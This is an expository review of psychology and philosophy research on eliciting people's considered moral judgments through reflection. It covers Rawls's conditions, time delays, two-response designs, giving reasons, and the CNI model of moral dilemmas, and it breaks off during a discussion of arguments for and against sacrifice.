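# Eliciting considered values from individuals through structured reflection

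## What considered values are and how reflection is studied

By reflection, philosophers and psychologists usually mean stepping back from a first impulse and then consciously reconsidering it. For example, when a charity asks someone how much they would like to donate, they might name the first amount that feels right. They might then consider whether it is enough and whether they can afford it, and either keep that amount or decide they can give a good deal more. *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* (Byrd, 2021), a review of the research, begins with a question of this kind.

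Eliciting considered values means trying to get the answer a person settles on after some care, rather than the snap answer that comes to mind at once. The more careful answer is closer to what philosophers call a considered judgment. Anyone who needs to know what other people value, whether to test a moral theory or to write a policy, has to choose which of these answers to count. The choice matters only if the two answers differ, and experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

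Preferences, moral judgments and values are easily confused. A preference ranks options by what a person wants, as when a donor would rather give to a hospice than to an opera house. In a moral judgment, a person deems something right or wrong. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, defines moral judgments as evaluations of a person's actions or character against virtues that a culture or subculture treats as obligatory. The definition is deliberately broad. Haidt points out that people in some health-conscious circles look down morally on those who eat cheeseburgers, though most philosophers would not call a low-fat diet a virtue. A value is more general than a preference or a judgment. It is a standing concern, such as generosity or honesty, that a person uses to tell good choices from poor ones in many situations.

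So the donor may prefer to keep the money, judge that keeping it would be wrong, and hold generosity as the value behind that judgment. Most of the experiments record verdicts on single cases, so they are studies of moral judgment. People can change their verdict without changing their values. A donor who decides to give more may have cared about generosity all along and only now checked how much they could afford.

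### When a judgment counts as considered

The standard account comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, was looking for a reasonable method of settling conflicts between people's interests. He starts with the people who do the judging. A competent moral judge needs only normal intelligence, knows the ordinary facts of life and the particular facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, tries to allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine what an interest means to the people who have it. Such a judge does not take their own preferences as the measure of what other people's interests are worth. Rawls then sets seven conditions for a considered judgment:

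1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain personally from the decision.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, which rules out hypothetical cases. Preferably it is also an ordinary case and not an especially hard one.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
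5. The judge feels certain of the judgment.
6. The judgment is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way.
7. The judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

The seventh condition excludes judgments derived from a moral principle, because Rawls wanted to use the judgments to test such principles, and a judgment cannot test the principle it was derived from. He calls judgments that meet this condition "intuitive", but they need not be impulsive. They may follow a long inquiry into the facts and a good deal of thought about consequences. A considered judgment can therefore be intuitive in this sense, though some of the later psychology can give the impression that the two are opposites.

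Two of the other conditions are very demanding. The ban on hypothetical cases would exclude nearly every dilemma that psychologists use. The stability condition makes whether one person has a considered judgment depend on what other judges decide. If a third of competent judges decide a case one way, a third the opposite way, and the rest do not know, then nobody has a considered judgment about it, however long each of them has thought.

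Rawls's later version, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is much looser. He describes considered judgments as those in which our moral capacities are most likely to show "without distortion". He excludes judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. The remaining judgments come from a person who has the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. Rawls does not repeat the ban on hypothetical cases in this passage, and he declines to ask whether two people's considered judgments rest on the same principles, so this version can be used with one person at a time. In the sense relevant to the experiments, a considered judgment is a moral judgment that a person gives under conditions that favour care: enough time, relevant information, calm, and no stake in the answer.

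This definition lists conditions and leaves the content of the answer open. The *Outline* treats competence in the same way. If a competent judge were by definition someone who accepts certain principles, the agreement of competent judges could not count in favour of those principles. Similarly, a researcher who called an answer considered only when it saved the most lives could not find out whether reflection leads people to save the most lives.

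Considered judgments can still be wrong. Rawls expected some irregularities to remain even in judgments made under good conditions, and he thought a person might revise a judgment after finding a principle that explains most of their other judgments. He used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state a person reaches when their judgments and principles fit each other after this kind of adjustment.

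### Thin and thick reflection

Good conditions do not determine how a person should reflect. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) distinguish a thin conception of reflection from thicker ones. The thin conception requires only deliberation with attention, focus and mental effort. Thicker conceptions add a further requirement, such as a dialogue that draws out what an answer implies.

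Psychologists often use this problem to measure how inclined a person is to reflect in the thin sense: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Many people first think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Byrd reports a study in which people thought aloud while they worked on reflection tests without any mathematics in them. The best predictor of a good score was whether they stopped to reconsider their first response. He also warns that slow reasoning is not necessarily reflective, which limits what researchers can conclude from making people wait.

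The best-known argument for a thick conception arose in a dispute about surveys in which some philosophers had begun to put thought experiments to ordinary people. In one survey, Shaun Nichols described a psychopath who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but does not care. Nearly 85 per cent of the students surveyed said that the psychopath really does understand that it is wrong. This seemed to count against the view that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation with it.

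Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, replied that a survey like this collects only "surface intuitions", which may come from inattention, a poor grasp of the concept, or a wish to avoid a misleading impression. He argues that philosophers need robust intuitions, which are what competent speakers would say in good conditions if only the meaning of the words influenced them. To find these, a researcher has to talk to the respondent, a method he calls the Dialogue Model. The researcher goes through the answers, asks for reasons, checks that the respondent has understood the story without adding to it, brings up similar and contrasting cases, and asks whether the respondent still wants to say the same thing. With the psychopath, the researcher might describe a friend who claims to accept that eating meat is wrong but has no inclination to stop. If the respondent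 doubts that the friend really accepts this, that seems to conflict with their answer about the psychopath, and the researcher can point this out. Kauppinen concedes that the researcher may always be steering the respondent's answers.

Kneer and colleagues tested only thin reflection and used no moral dilemmas, but they raise two objections to thick conceptions. The first is that philosophers' own judgments about cases may seldom meet the thick standard, which would then disqualify the people it was meant to protect. They call the second the stipulation problem. If a definition of reflection guarantees that no survey could capture a reflective answer, its defenders win the argument by definition and learn nothing about whether reflective people answer differently.

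The second objection is a good one against a definition that includes the quality of the result, but it has much less force against thick procedures. A researcher can define a dialogue by what the interviewer does, without assuming what effect it has, then give it to some people and not to others and compare their answers.

Kauppinen's argument also may not extend to values, because it is about concepts. Someone who forgets to carry a digit will accept the correction because they were trying to add, and a speaker who misapplies a word can likewise be corrected by a shared rule. A person torn between generosity to strangers and duty to their family may have no such rule. If their answer changes during the conversation, they may have corrected a mistake, formed a new view, or given in to the interviewer. Kauppinen also observes that reflecting on a case can leave people less sure of their reactions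 to it, which creates a difficulty for anyone who also follows Rawls in setting hesitant judgments aside.

### Three stock cases and two theories

Most experiments on moral reflection use the same few stories. In two of them, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path, which will kill him and save the five. In both cases, the utilitarian response is to act, because that has the best total outcome, and the norm-conforming response is to refuse, because acting breaks the norm against killing. Many people who would pull the switch would not push the man, even though both actions kill one person and save five.

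The third story comes from Haidt and his collaborators. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France, decide to have sex once. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to repeat it, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. Most people say at once that it was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest emotional harm, though there was none in the story. Many end by saying that they know it is wrong but cannot explain why. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

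Haidt's explanation is the social intuitionist model, on which a quick intuition produces the verdict and reasoning mostly comes afterwards, to defend it. Reasons influence judgment mainly between people, when one person's argument sets off a new intuition in another. People are also swayed simply by knowing that their friends hold a view. Private reasoning can overturn a verdict too, either by force of logic or when someone imagines another person's position and feels differently, but Haidt thinks the first of these is rare and that private reflection in general contributes less than discussion with others. If he is right, extra time by itself should change few answers, and asking for reasons should mostly produce justifications. He also warns that making interviewees search for the reasons behind their attitudes can temporarily shift those attitudes, so the interview may not record what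 they really believe. Haidt offers the model as a plausible alternative to older theories, not as established fact, and it describes how people judge rather than how they should.

The dual-process view starts from the same division between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. It adds that in moral dilemmas, intuition tends to favour the norm while reflection tends to favour the better total outcome. Byrd traces the idea to a 2004 brain-imaging study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, in which activity in areas associated with reflective reasoning predicted more consequentialist answers, which judge an act by its results. Psychologists later found some evidence that reflection also causes such answers. If it does, people who think for longer about the footbridge dilemma should be more willing to push. Results since then have been mixed. Byrd lists failures to replicate, studies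 that also link reflection to norm-conforming judgments, and several experimental attempts to increase reflection that had underwhelming effects.

Haidt describes his model as fully compatible with dual-process theories in general. But the two theories disagree about what slow thinking usually does once it starts, and the experiments can address that disagreement.

### Two ways to run the experiment

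To test whether a procedure changes people's answers, researchers can compare different groups of people or compare the same people's answers before and after it. In the first design, which Kneer and colleagues used, researchers randomly assign participants to answer either straight away or after the procedure. Everybody answers only once, so nobody feels pressure to be consistent with an earlier answer. But this design shows only the net effect on the group. If the procedure moves 20 per cent of people from "wrong" to "acceptable" and another 20 per cent the other way, the groups' results look identical although 40 per cent of people have changed their minds.

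In the second design, each person answers before and after the procedure, so the researcher sees *a* and *b* separately. This suits the aim of finding out what one individual thinks on reflection, but it has two difficulties. First, a person who has already committed to an answer has something to defend, and if the social intuitionist model is correct, they will probably use the extra time to defend it. Second, some people answer differently when a researcher merely repeats the question (test-retest change), so the study needs a control group that answers twice with nothing in between. If 40 per cent change their answer after the procedure and 12 per cent change in the control group (invented figures), only about 28 percentage points of the change can be attributed to the procedure.

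The procedures range roughly from simple to involved. The simplest is a forced delay, a fixed interval in which participants can read and think but cannot yet answer. Researchers have also asked people to write down their own reasons, and have shown them reasons written by someone else. In a values-card interview, the interviewer talks with a person about their choices and produces a short text that states one thing the person values. Participants can then compare cards and say which value is wiser in a given situation, and their comparisons form a network called a moral graph. In reflective-equilibrium questioning, participants see where their own judgments conflict and say what they want to change.

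## Making people wait before they answer

Researchers can easily impose a delay in an online survey by keeping the answer buttons inactive until a countdown reaches zero. Some also tell participants to use the time to think carefully. The delay stops people from answering the moment they finish reading, but it does not make them think about the question.

A deadline, unlike a delay, requires participants to answer before time runs out. Many experiments compare a group given a deadline with a group given a delay. This is a good way to find out whether time matters, but it cannot show whether the deadline or the delay made the difference. Suppose that 40 per cent of people with a deadline and 50 per cent of people with a delay say that the bystander should pull the switch (invented figures). If 50 per cent of people with no time rules also say so, the deadline accounts for the whole gap and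 waiting had no effect. If the untimed figure is 40 per cent, the delay accounts for the whole gap. Anyone who wants to use a delay to elicit considered values therefore needs an untimed group to show how people answer when left alone.

### Moral dilemmas

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, gave 67 psychology students at the University of Basel ten dilemmas and asked whether the proposed action was morally right. These dilemmas had split opinion fairly evenly in a pilot study, which left room for answers to move in either direction. The students had up to 35 seconds to read each story before the question appeared. Half then had at most eight seconds to answer, and the other half had to wait three minutes before answering.

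On the dual-process view, a deadline should matter most when the norm-conforming response has the strongest emotional pull. Suter and Hertwig therefore looked separately at three "high-conflict" dilemmas, in which someone directly harms one person as a means of saving others, for example by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. Students with the deadline gave the norm-conforming response to 52 per cent of these dilemmas, compared with 31 per cent for students who waited. The groups did not differ significantly on the other seven dilemmas.

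This fits the dual-process prediction well, though it rests on three dilemmas and about 33 students per group. It is less clear that the waiting contributed to the result. In a second experiment, Suter and Hertwig removed the timer and told half of another 80 students to answer quickly and intuitively, and the rest to take as long as they liked. The students told to answer quickly took about 4.5 seconds on average and gave the norm-conforming response to 50 per cent of the high-conflict dilemmas. The others took about 12 seconds and gave it to 32 per cent, which is close to the rate among the students who had to wait three minutes.

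Another 34 students spent three minutes on a distraction and then answered intuitively. They gave the norm-conforming response 31 per cent of the time, the same rate as those who had spent the three minutes thinking. Suter and Hertwig suggest that the distracted students went on processing the dilemma unconsciously. A simpler explanation is that being rushed made people more reluctant to approve of violence, while people who were not rushed answered similarly whether they had been thinking or distracted. Neither experiment had an untimed group without special instructions, so both explanations remain open.

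*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger experiment in Sweden, Austria and the United States. In it, 543 people had at most 35 seconds to answer each of four dilemmas, and another 559 had to wait 35 seconds before they could answer. The first group gave utilitarian responses 48.6 per cent of the time and the second 45.3 per cent. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.10, so a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten if timing made no difference).

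The effect of waiting differed between dilemmas. In the footbridge case, 25 per cent of people with the deadline approved of pushing the man, compared with 15 per cent of those who waited. In the switch case the figures were 66 and 59 per cent. Both differences are significant and are the reverse of what the dual-process view predicts. The lifeboat dilemma fit the prediction, with 46 per cent approving under the deadline and 51 per cent after the delay, but this difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and country. In their version the injured passenger would have died anyway, which may make the case easier to think through than the footbridge.

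The overall result is less informative than its sample size suggests, because the two groups may have had much the same experience. Suter and Hertwig's participants took about 27 seconds just to read similar stories. If Tinghög's participants read at a similar speed, a 35-second deadline left them several seconds to decide, and a 35-second delay made them wait only a few seconds after reading. When Tinghög and colleagues tested their approach on a puzzle about drawing a coloured jellybean from one of two bowls, it did produce intuitive answers. But that test used a 7-second deadline and a 20-second delay, so it does not show that the timings for the dilemmas worked.

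They also point out that time pressure changed people's financial risk-taking in the same experiment, and that a second method, cognitive load, gave a similar result. Cognitive load means tiring or occupying the mind so that less of it is free for the dilemma. Some students had to concentrate on a silent video while ignoring words on the screen, and others also had to remember seven-digit numbers while they answered. Students under load gave utilitarian responses 46.0 per cent of the time, against 50.7 per cent in the control group. The difference is in the direction the dual-process view predicts, but again it is not significant.

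One possible explanation offered by Tinghög and colleagues is that people may apply rules such as "don't do harm" or "save the most lives" without effort because they worked out their views years earlier. A quick answer can then be the product of a great deal of reflection done before the experiment, and asking such a person to wait another half-minute would be unlikely to change it.

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled published experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone harms one person to save others. The experiments imposed deadlines or cognitive load, tired participants out beforehand, or prompted them to think in a particular way. The combined effect was in the direction that the dual-process view predicts but was not statistically significant, even when Rehren looked only at the more emotional, personal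 dilemmas.

Reflection might have more effect on other moral questions. In 2021, François Jaquet and Florian Cova published five studies that went beyond sacrificial dilemmas to harmless violations (such as the story of Julie and Mark), the difference between doing and allowing harm, how much people owe to strangers in need, and what justifies punishment. They put participants under cognitive load in the first study and under a strict time limit in the second. They tried to encourage reflection in the other three, either with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer or by telling people to reflect. They found strong support for the dual-process view on harmless violations and partial support on duties to help, but not support on every question. The results suggest that reflection may matter more in some moral debates than in others, but none of the studies relied on a forced delay, so they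 don't show that making people wait gets them to reflect.

Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, say the effects of time pressure and prompts to reflect have been hard to replicate. They suggest that these methods may not change how much people reflect, and cite Jaquet and Cova's fourth study in support. If so, the null results would not count against the dual-process view. But it would also mean that a short delay does not help elicit considered answers, because it does not make people reflect more.

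The evidence that generally reflective people give more utilitarian responses is more consistent. But Gouiran and Cova note that this link appears when researchers ask whether the sacrifice is permissible, but not when they ask whether it is recommended or required. A utilitarian should say it is required. In two of their own studies, with 455 and 428 participants, more reflective people were also more lenient about minor wrongdoing, and this leniency helped explain the link. So a reflective person who says that pushing the man is acceptable may just be slower to condemn people, and may not especially care about the best total outcome. Suter and Hertwig, like Tinghög and colleagues, asked whether the act was "morally right", which participants could read as either permissible or required.

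### Punishing people who cheat

The most direct evidence that a delay can change moral behaviour comes from *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024), in which participants played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a different partner. Each player gained 10 cents if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 cents and the cooperator lost 10. The participant could then pay a small sum to take ten times as much from the partner. Participants learned only at the end that their partners were computer programs.

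The researchers were mainly interested in moral punishment, by which they mean a cooperator punishing a defector. Some people punish more or less indiscriminately, so simply counting punishments would be misleading. If *m* is the probability of moral punishment and *b* is the probability that someone punishes whatever the partner did, then the chance that a cooperator punishes a defector is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *b*.

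When both players have cooperated there is nothing to punish, so the rate of punishment in those rounds gives an estimate of *b*. The researchers can then work out *m* from the rounds in which a cooperator met a defector. For example, if cooperators punished defectors 55 per cent of the time and other cooperators 10 per cent of the time (invented figures), *m* would be 50 per cent.

In the first experiment, with 206 people, a five-second deadline reduced moral punishment and increased indiscriminate punishment, compared with unlimited time. The researchers had also encouraged the group with unlimited time to decide carefully, so it was not an ordinary control group. The difference in speed was small, with typical punishment decisions taking 2.4 seconds with the deadline and 3.5 seconds without it.

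Only the second experiment tests a delay properly. Half of 508 participants decided on punishment at their own pace, typically in 2.8 seconds. The other half saw the punishment options immediately but could not select one for 30 seconds, while a message asked them to deliberate. The group that waited showed more moral punishment and more of what the researchers call hypocritical punishment, in which people who had defected punished other defectors. This group also cooperated less, although the researchers had not delayed that decision. The researchers suggest that the instructions may have made people more deliberate throughout the game.

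This experiment combined the delay with an instruction to deliberate, so it cannot separate their effects. The third experiment shows that instructions can matter a good deal. All 527 participants waited 30 seconds, but the researchers asked some to consider whether punishment would be profitable and others to consider how fair their partner had been and whether the partner deserved punishment. Those who had thought about fairness punished defectors more often. No group waited without a topic, so it is unclear whether thinking about fairness raised punishment, thinking about money lowered it, or both.

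Philippsen and colleagues conclude that undirected deliberation tends to increase moral punishment, but that its effect depends on what people deliberate about. This seems right, but the effects were small, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. The participants had also just lost money to the people they were punishing. Some may have wanted revenge, and all had a stake in the decision, so it was not a considered judgment in Rawls's sense. Still, what people decide after a wait can depend on what the researcher suggests they think about, so anyone who wants to know another person's values would have to be very careful with that suggestion.

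### Adding payment, reasons and a puzzle

Waiting half a minute may be too weak an intervention, and people may need some incentive to use the time. Kneer and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 1,803 people. The delay group had to wait 40 or 60 seconds, about twice as long as a leisurely reading of most of the cases would take, and was told to read slowly and imagine variations on the case. A second group expected double pay for the "right" answer, although everyone in it received the money. A third knew they would have to explain their answer in detail, and a fourth first solved a mathematical puzzle meant to make them think analytically. The control group just read the case and answered.

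The cases were about knowledge and reference, not morality. Kneer and colleagues chose them because nearly all philosophers agree on the answers while many other people do not, so they could check whether reflection moved people toward the philosophers' answers.

| Case | Question | People | Effect of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda reads the correct time from a clock that has been broken for days | Does she know the time? | 179 | Not significant (p = 0.36) |
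| The same case, with only the payment, reasons and control groups | The same | 264 | Significant (p = 0.017) |
| Kate has studied the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, goes blank in the exam, and hesitantly writes the right year | Does she know it? Or, for other participants, does she believe it? | 385 | Not significant (p = 0.86) |
| A film boss adopts a profitable policy and does not care that it will also make the films better, or worse | Did he know, or believe, that it would? | 701 | Not significant (p = 0.85) |
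| A man called Gödel took the credit for a theorem that his friend Schmidt had proved | Whom does someone mean by "Gödel" if all they have heard is that he proved the theorem? | 274 | Not significant (p = 0.28) |

The only significant result was in the second experiment, where people who expected extra pay were more likely to say that Wanda knows the time. Most philosophers deny this, so the result is the opposite of what one would expect if reflection produced agreement with philosophers. Kneer and colleagues count the demand for reasons as having had the same effect, but the difference between that group and the control group was not significant by itself (p = 0.15). The delay produced no significant change in any of the four experiments that included it.

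Participants who chose to take longer did not answer differently from those who were quick, and those who said they enjoy analytical thinking mostly answered like everyone else. These experiments show little sign that thin reflection matters for cases of this kind.

Kneer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out small effects. The first experiment had only 38 people in the delay group and 39 in the control group, so even a difference of 15 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The later experiments were larger, but two of them also divided people among more conditions. Kneer and colleagues argue that a small effect would not remove the disagreement between philosophers and the public, which is often very large. In the exam case, for example, more than 80 per cent of the control group said that Kate knew the date, but only about 30 per cent of those asked whether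 she believed it said that she did.

The control group may also have answered fairly carefully. Kneer and colleagues excluded everyone who failed a test of attention or comprehension, which in the exam case meant 233 people, well over a third of those who took part. The remaining participants had read the story properly, so the results are more relevant to a good survey than to a careless one. If people already understand the question, giving them an extra minute, a few cents or a puzzle seems to add very little.

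Reflection may still change moral judgments. Wanda's clock provokes little emotion, and the dual-process view concerns conflicts between emotion and calculation. Thick reflection might also do more than thin reflection, as Kneer and colleagues admit. During a silent wait, participants have only the case and their own thoughts, so some researchers have combined a delay with arguments of different strengths.

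### Taking two answers from the same person

The experiments described so far compared groups, so they couldn't show what a particular person would have said a minute earlier. The two-response method collects two answers from each person. Participants first read a dilemma and answer under a time limit while holding something unrelated in memory, both of which are meant to prevent deliberation. They then consider the same dilemma again, without the time limit or memory task, and give a final answer. Researchers can see whose answer changed and in which direction.

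Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, used this method to test whether people reach a utilitarian response by correcting a first impulse to follow the norm. If so, most people who finish with a utilitarian response should have started with a norm-following one. Instead, most had already given the utilitarian response before they deliberated.

Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, found evidence that people who give the norm-conforming response also sense intuitively that more lives are at stake. Together, the two papers suggest that many people feel the pull of both considerations from the start, and that their answer depends on which is stronger. This is a problem for the usual interpretation of Suter and Hertwig's result, which is that a deadline cuts people off from a utilitarian thought that arrives only later. The deadline may instead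 have changed how much weight people gave to each consideration, for example by making violence seem more alarming.

As with any before-and-after design, the method has to allow for people who stick to an answer because they have just given it, and for people who would change it if merely asked again. The memory task and deadline also cannot rule out deliberation before the first answer, since some people are quick enough to think a little anyway. But this hidden deliberation would have to be common to explain why so many people gave a utilitarian response at once.

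De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, argues that when someone changes their answer, it is a mistake to treat the later one as a correction. Psychologists often call slow, deliberate thinking "System 2", and De Neys says that its long association with right answers has led people to assume that whatever it produces must be right. Arithmetic settles which answer to the bat-and-ball problem is correct, but the footbridge dilemma has no such independent check, so a slower answer to it needs some other argument in its favour.

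### Waiting overnight

The longest wait in these experiments was three minutes, which is not much time to reconsider one's values. Economists have tried much longer delays in surveys about how much people would pay for something. In a "time to think" survey, the interviewer describes a service and comes back the next day for the answer. Dale Whittington and colleagues did this in a 1992 study of water supply in Nigeria, and people who had the night to think said they would pay less than people who answered immediately. Later surveys about vaccines also used overnight waits.

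These surveys measure preferences, and moral judgments may not respond to waiting in the same way. A lower offer after a wait may just mean that someone has checked how much money they have. An overnight wait also lets people talk to their family and neighbours, which a countdown on a screen does not. If Haidt is right that discussion changes more minds than private reflection, those conversations may matter more than the extra hours.

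## Asking people for their own reasons

Asking people for reasons may change what they think about, even if it doesn't change how long they think, because they have to look for something that would justify their answer. If they are only made to wait, they can think about anything, or nothing. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, call what people think about the content of reflection and how long they think the degree. They tried to change the content, whereas deadlines, delays and memory tasks mainly affect the degree and have had inconsistent effects on moral judgment.

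### Thinking about reasons or about gut reactions

In their first experiment, 165 Americans read 48 short stories online and said whether the action in each was acceptable. The researchers told about half of them to think carefully about reasons that would justify their responses, and warned them that they would have to explain some of their decisions at the end. They told the rest to go with their gut reaction and said no explanation would be necessary.

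A second experiment repeated this in a laboratory with 249 psychology students. The third had 503 participants in the United Kingdom and added a group that was told to take a moment to think about their gut reactions. This group also had to stop and think, but not about reasons, so it helps show whether any effect comes from thinking in general.

Some of the stories resembled the trolley cases, in that the action broke a norm but led to the better outcome. The usual measure is whether people accept such actions. When Ng and colleagues combined the three experiments, people who had thought about reasons were about as likely as everyone else to accept them (p = 0.19). But this measure can miss a real change, because different attitudes can lead to the same answer.

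### The CNI model

Someone who refuses to push a man off a footbridge to save five people may be following the norm against killing, or may be reluctant to intervene in anything. Someone who agrees may want to save the five, or may just not mind killing very much. Their answer to one dilemma doesn't show which reason they had. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues introduced the CNI model to separate these reasons in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017). The model requires four versions of each story.

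In the first of four versions of a dilemma, a police officer could beat a suspect to find a hidden bomb. A norm forbids the beating, but the beating would save lives. In the second, the officer is only looking for stolen paintings, so the beating breaks the norm and also does more harm than good. In the other two, a colleague is about to beat the suspect and the officer could step in, so the norm favours acting. Stepping in leads to the better outcome if only the paintings are at stake, but to the worse one if there is a bomb.

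The model describes each answer with up to three steps. With probability *C*, the person chooses whatever has the better outcome. If consequences do not settle the answer, the person follows the norm with probability *N*. If neither settles it, the person chooses inaction with probability *I* and action with probability 1 − *I*. So *C* measures sensitivity to consequences, *N* sensitivity to norms, and *I* a general preference for inaction, with 0.5 meaning no preference.

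In a trolley-type case, a person accepts the action if consequences decide the matter, or if nothing does and they happen to favour acting:

P(action) = *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

With *C* = 0.3, *N* = 0.4 and *I* = 0.5, the usual score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.51. If *N* rises to 0.5, the score becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.475. Sensitivity to norms has risen by a quarter, but the score has fallen by only 3.5 percentage points, which a researcher could easily miss.

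The table gives the equations for all four types, with the same invented values. The last two columns show the average number of actions people accepted, out of 12 of each type, in the combined experiments by Ng and colleagues.

| Type of dilemma | P(action) | *N* = 0.4 | *N* = 0.5 | Accepted, no reasons | Accepted, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the action, benefits exceed costs | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.51 | 0.475 | 4.93 | 4.71 |
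| Norm forbids the action, costs exceed benefits | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.21 | 0.175 | 1.83 | 1.60 |
| Norm requires the action, benefits exceed costs | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.79 | 0.825 | 9.93 | 10.15 |
| Norm requires the action, costs exceed benefits | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.49 | 0.525 | 6.70 | 6.96 |

A change in *I* can hide the effect completely. If *N* rises to 0.5 while *I* falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the trolley-type score is still 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.51.

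Comparing the versions avoids this problem. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves *C*, and subtracting the first from the third leaves (1 − *C*)*N*, which *I* does not affect. In the example, (1 − *C*)*N* rises from 0.28 to 0.35, twice the change in the trolley-type score. In practice, researchers use a computer to find the values of *C*, *N* and *I* that best fit all four rates at once.

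### What thinking about reasons changed

In all three experiments, *N* was higher among people who thought about reasons than among people who went with their gut reactions. It was 0.49 compared with 0.40 in the first experiment (*d* = 0.54), 0.62 compared with 0.56 in the second (*d* = 0.36), and 0.67 compared with 0.61 in the third (*d* = 0.36). The standardised effect size *d* is the difference between groups divided by the spread within them, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the third experiment, people who thought about their gut reactions had an *N* of 0.59, which was no higher than among people who simply followed their gut reactions and lower than in the reasons group (*d* = 0.46).

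The other two measures did not change consistently. *C* rose only in the second experiment. *I* fell slightly in the first (not quite significantly), rose in the second and did not change significantly in the third.

The effect on norms does not seem to come from spending more time. In the first experiment, the reasons group took about 26 minutes over the stories and the gut-reaction group about 21. Most of this gap disappeared when Ng and colleagues left out 11 people with extreme times, but the difference in *N* remained (*d* = 0.47). In the third experiment, all three groups took about 22 minutes. These totals include reading time, so a second or two of extra thought per story could go unnoticed. The comparison with people who thought about their gut reactions is more convincing, because those people were also told to pause.

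This result fits poorly with the dual-process view, which suggests that looking for reasons should make people pay more attention to costs and benefits. It also fits poorly with the view that moral reasons are always afterthoughts, because then asking for reasons should not change the verdict at all. But the effect is small. In the combined data, thinking about reasons changed about one answer in 48.

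The cause of the effect is also uncertain. Only the reasons group expected to explain themselves. Ng and colleagues point out that people look more favourably on those who follow moral norms, so participants may have moved towards answers that would be easy to defend in public. If so, asking people to explain themselves would be a poor way to find out what they value. Even mild embarrassment in front of a researcher gives them the kind of personal stake in their answers that Rawls wanted to rule out. An experiment could test this by asking some people to think of reasons that nobody else will see.

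The researchers also did not record what participants were thinking. They warn that the higher *N* shows only that people became more likely to reject actions that directly cause harm and to accept actions that directly prevent it, not that they thought more about rules. The effect was much smaller, though still present, when the researchers dropped five of the 12 basic stories or calculated the three measures by another method.

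### Problems with the model

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, object to the CNI model's assumption that *C* and *N* are the same in every version of a story. To make norms and consequences agree, the writers of the dilemmas have to make the benefit of breaking the norm very small, such as sparing someone mild discomfort. People are unlikely to give such a small benefit as much weight as several lives. Refusing to harm someone may also be psychologically different from stopping another person who is about to do it. In earlier work, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer let participants skip dilemmas they could not decide, which provided enough information to estimate *C* and *N* separately for different versions. The best model needed eight numbers, while the original approach with a skip option would need four.

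A single *N* might therefore hide an effect that occurs in only some of the versions. This does not seem to have happened here, since the counts in the table change by similar amounts in all four rows.

It is harder to rule out that participants misread the stories. In two of the four versions, the norm and the consequences favour the same answer, so hardly anyone should choose the other one. But people who had not thought about reasons still accepted an average of 1.83 out of 12 actions that broke a norm and did more harm than good. The model cannot estimate *I* without some answers like this. Many of them may come from participants who were careless or who understood the story differently from its author. Thinking about reasons made such answers rarer, perhaps just because it made people follow the stories better. If that were the whole explanation, *C* should have risen too, but it rose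 in only one of three experiments.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer also found evidence in favour of letting people opt out when they feel conflicted. This seems sensible for anyone eliciting values. A person who has thought of good reasons on both sides may have reflected more than someone who quickly answers "yes", but a form with only two options will make them look the same.

### Reasons for and against

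Corral and Rutchick (2023), in *The effects of explicit reasoning on moral judgements*, compared time and content more directly. In each of their four experiments, between 802 and 1,029 participants read either the switch case or the footbridge case and rated how permissible it was to sacrifice one person for five. In the first two experiments, some participants looked through a list of eight arguments beforehand and ticked those they were considering. The arguments supported the most common answer to the case, opposed it, or were evenly mixed.

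Arguments for the common answer had no effect on the ratings. Opposing arguments and the mixed list both made people less willing to pull the switch. In the footbridge case, opposing arguments changed the ratings only in the second experiment, and the mixed list did not change them in either. Corral and Rutchick suggest that people already think of the supporting arguments themselves. Some of their data fit this well. People who saw four arguments on each side ticked about two on the supporting side and about 1.6 on the other.

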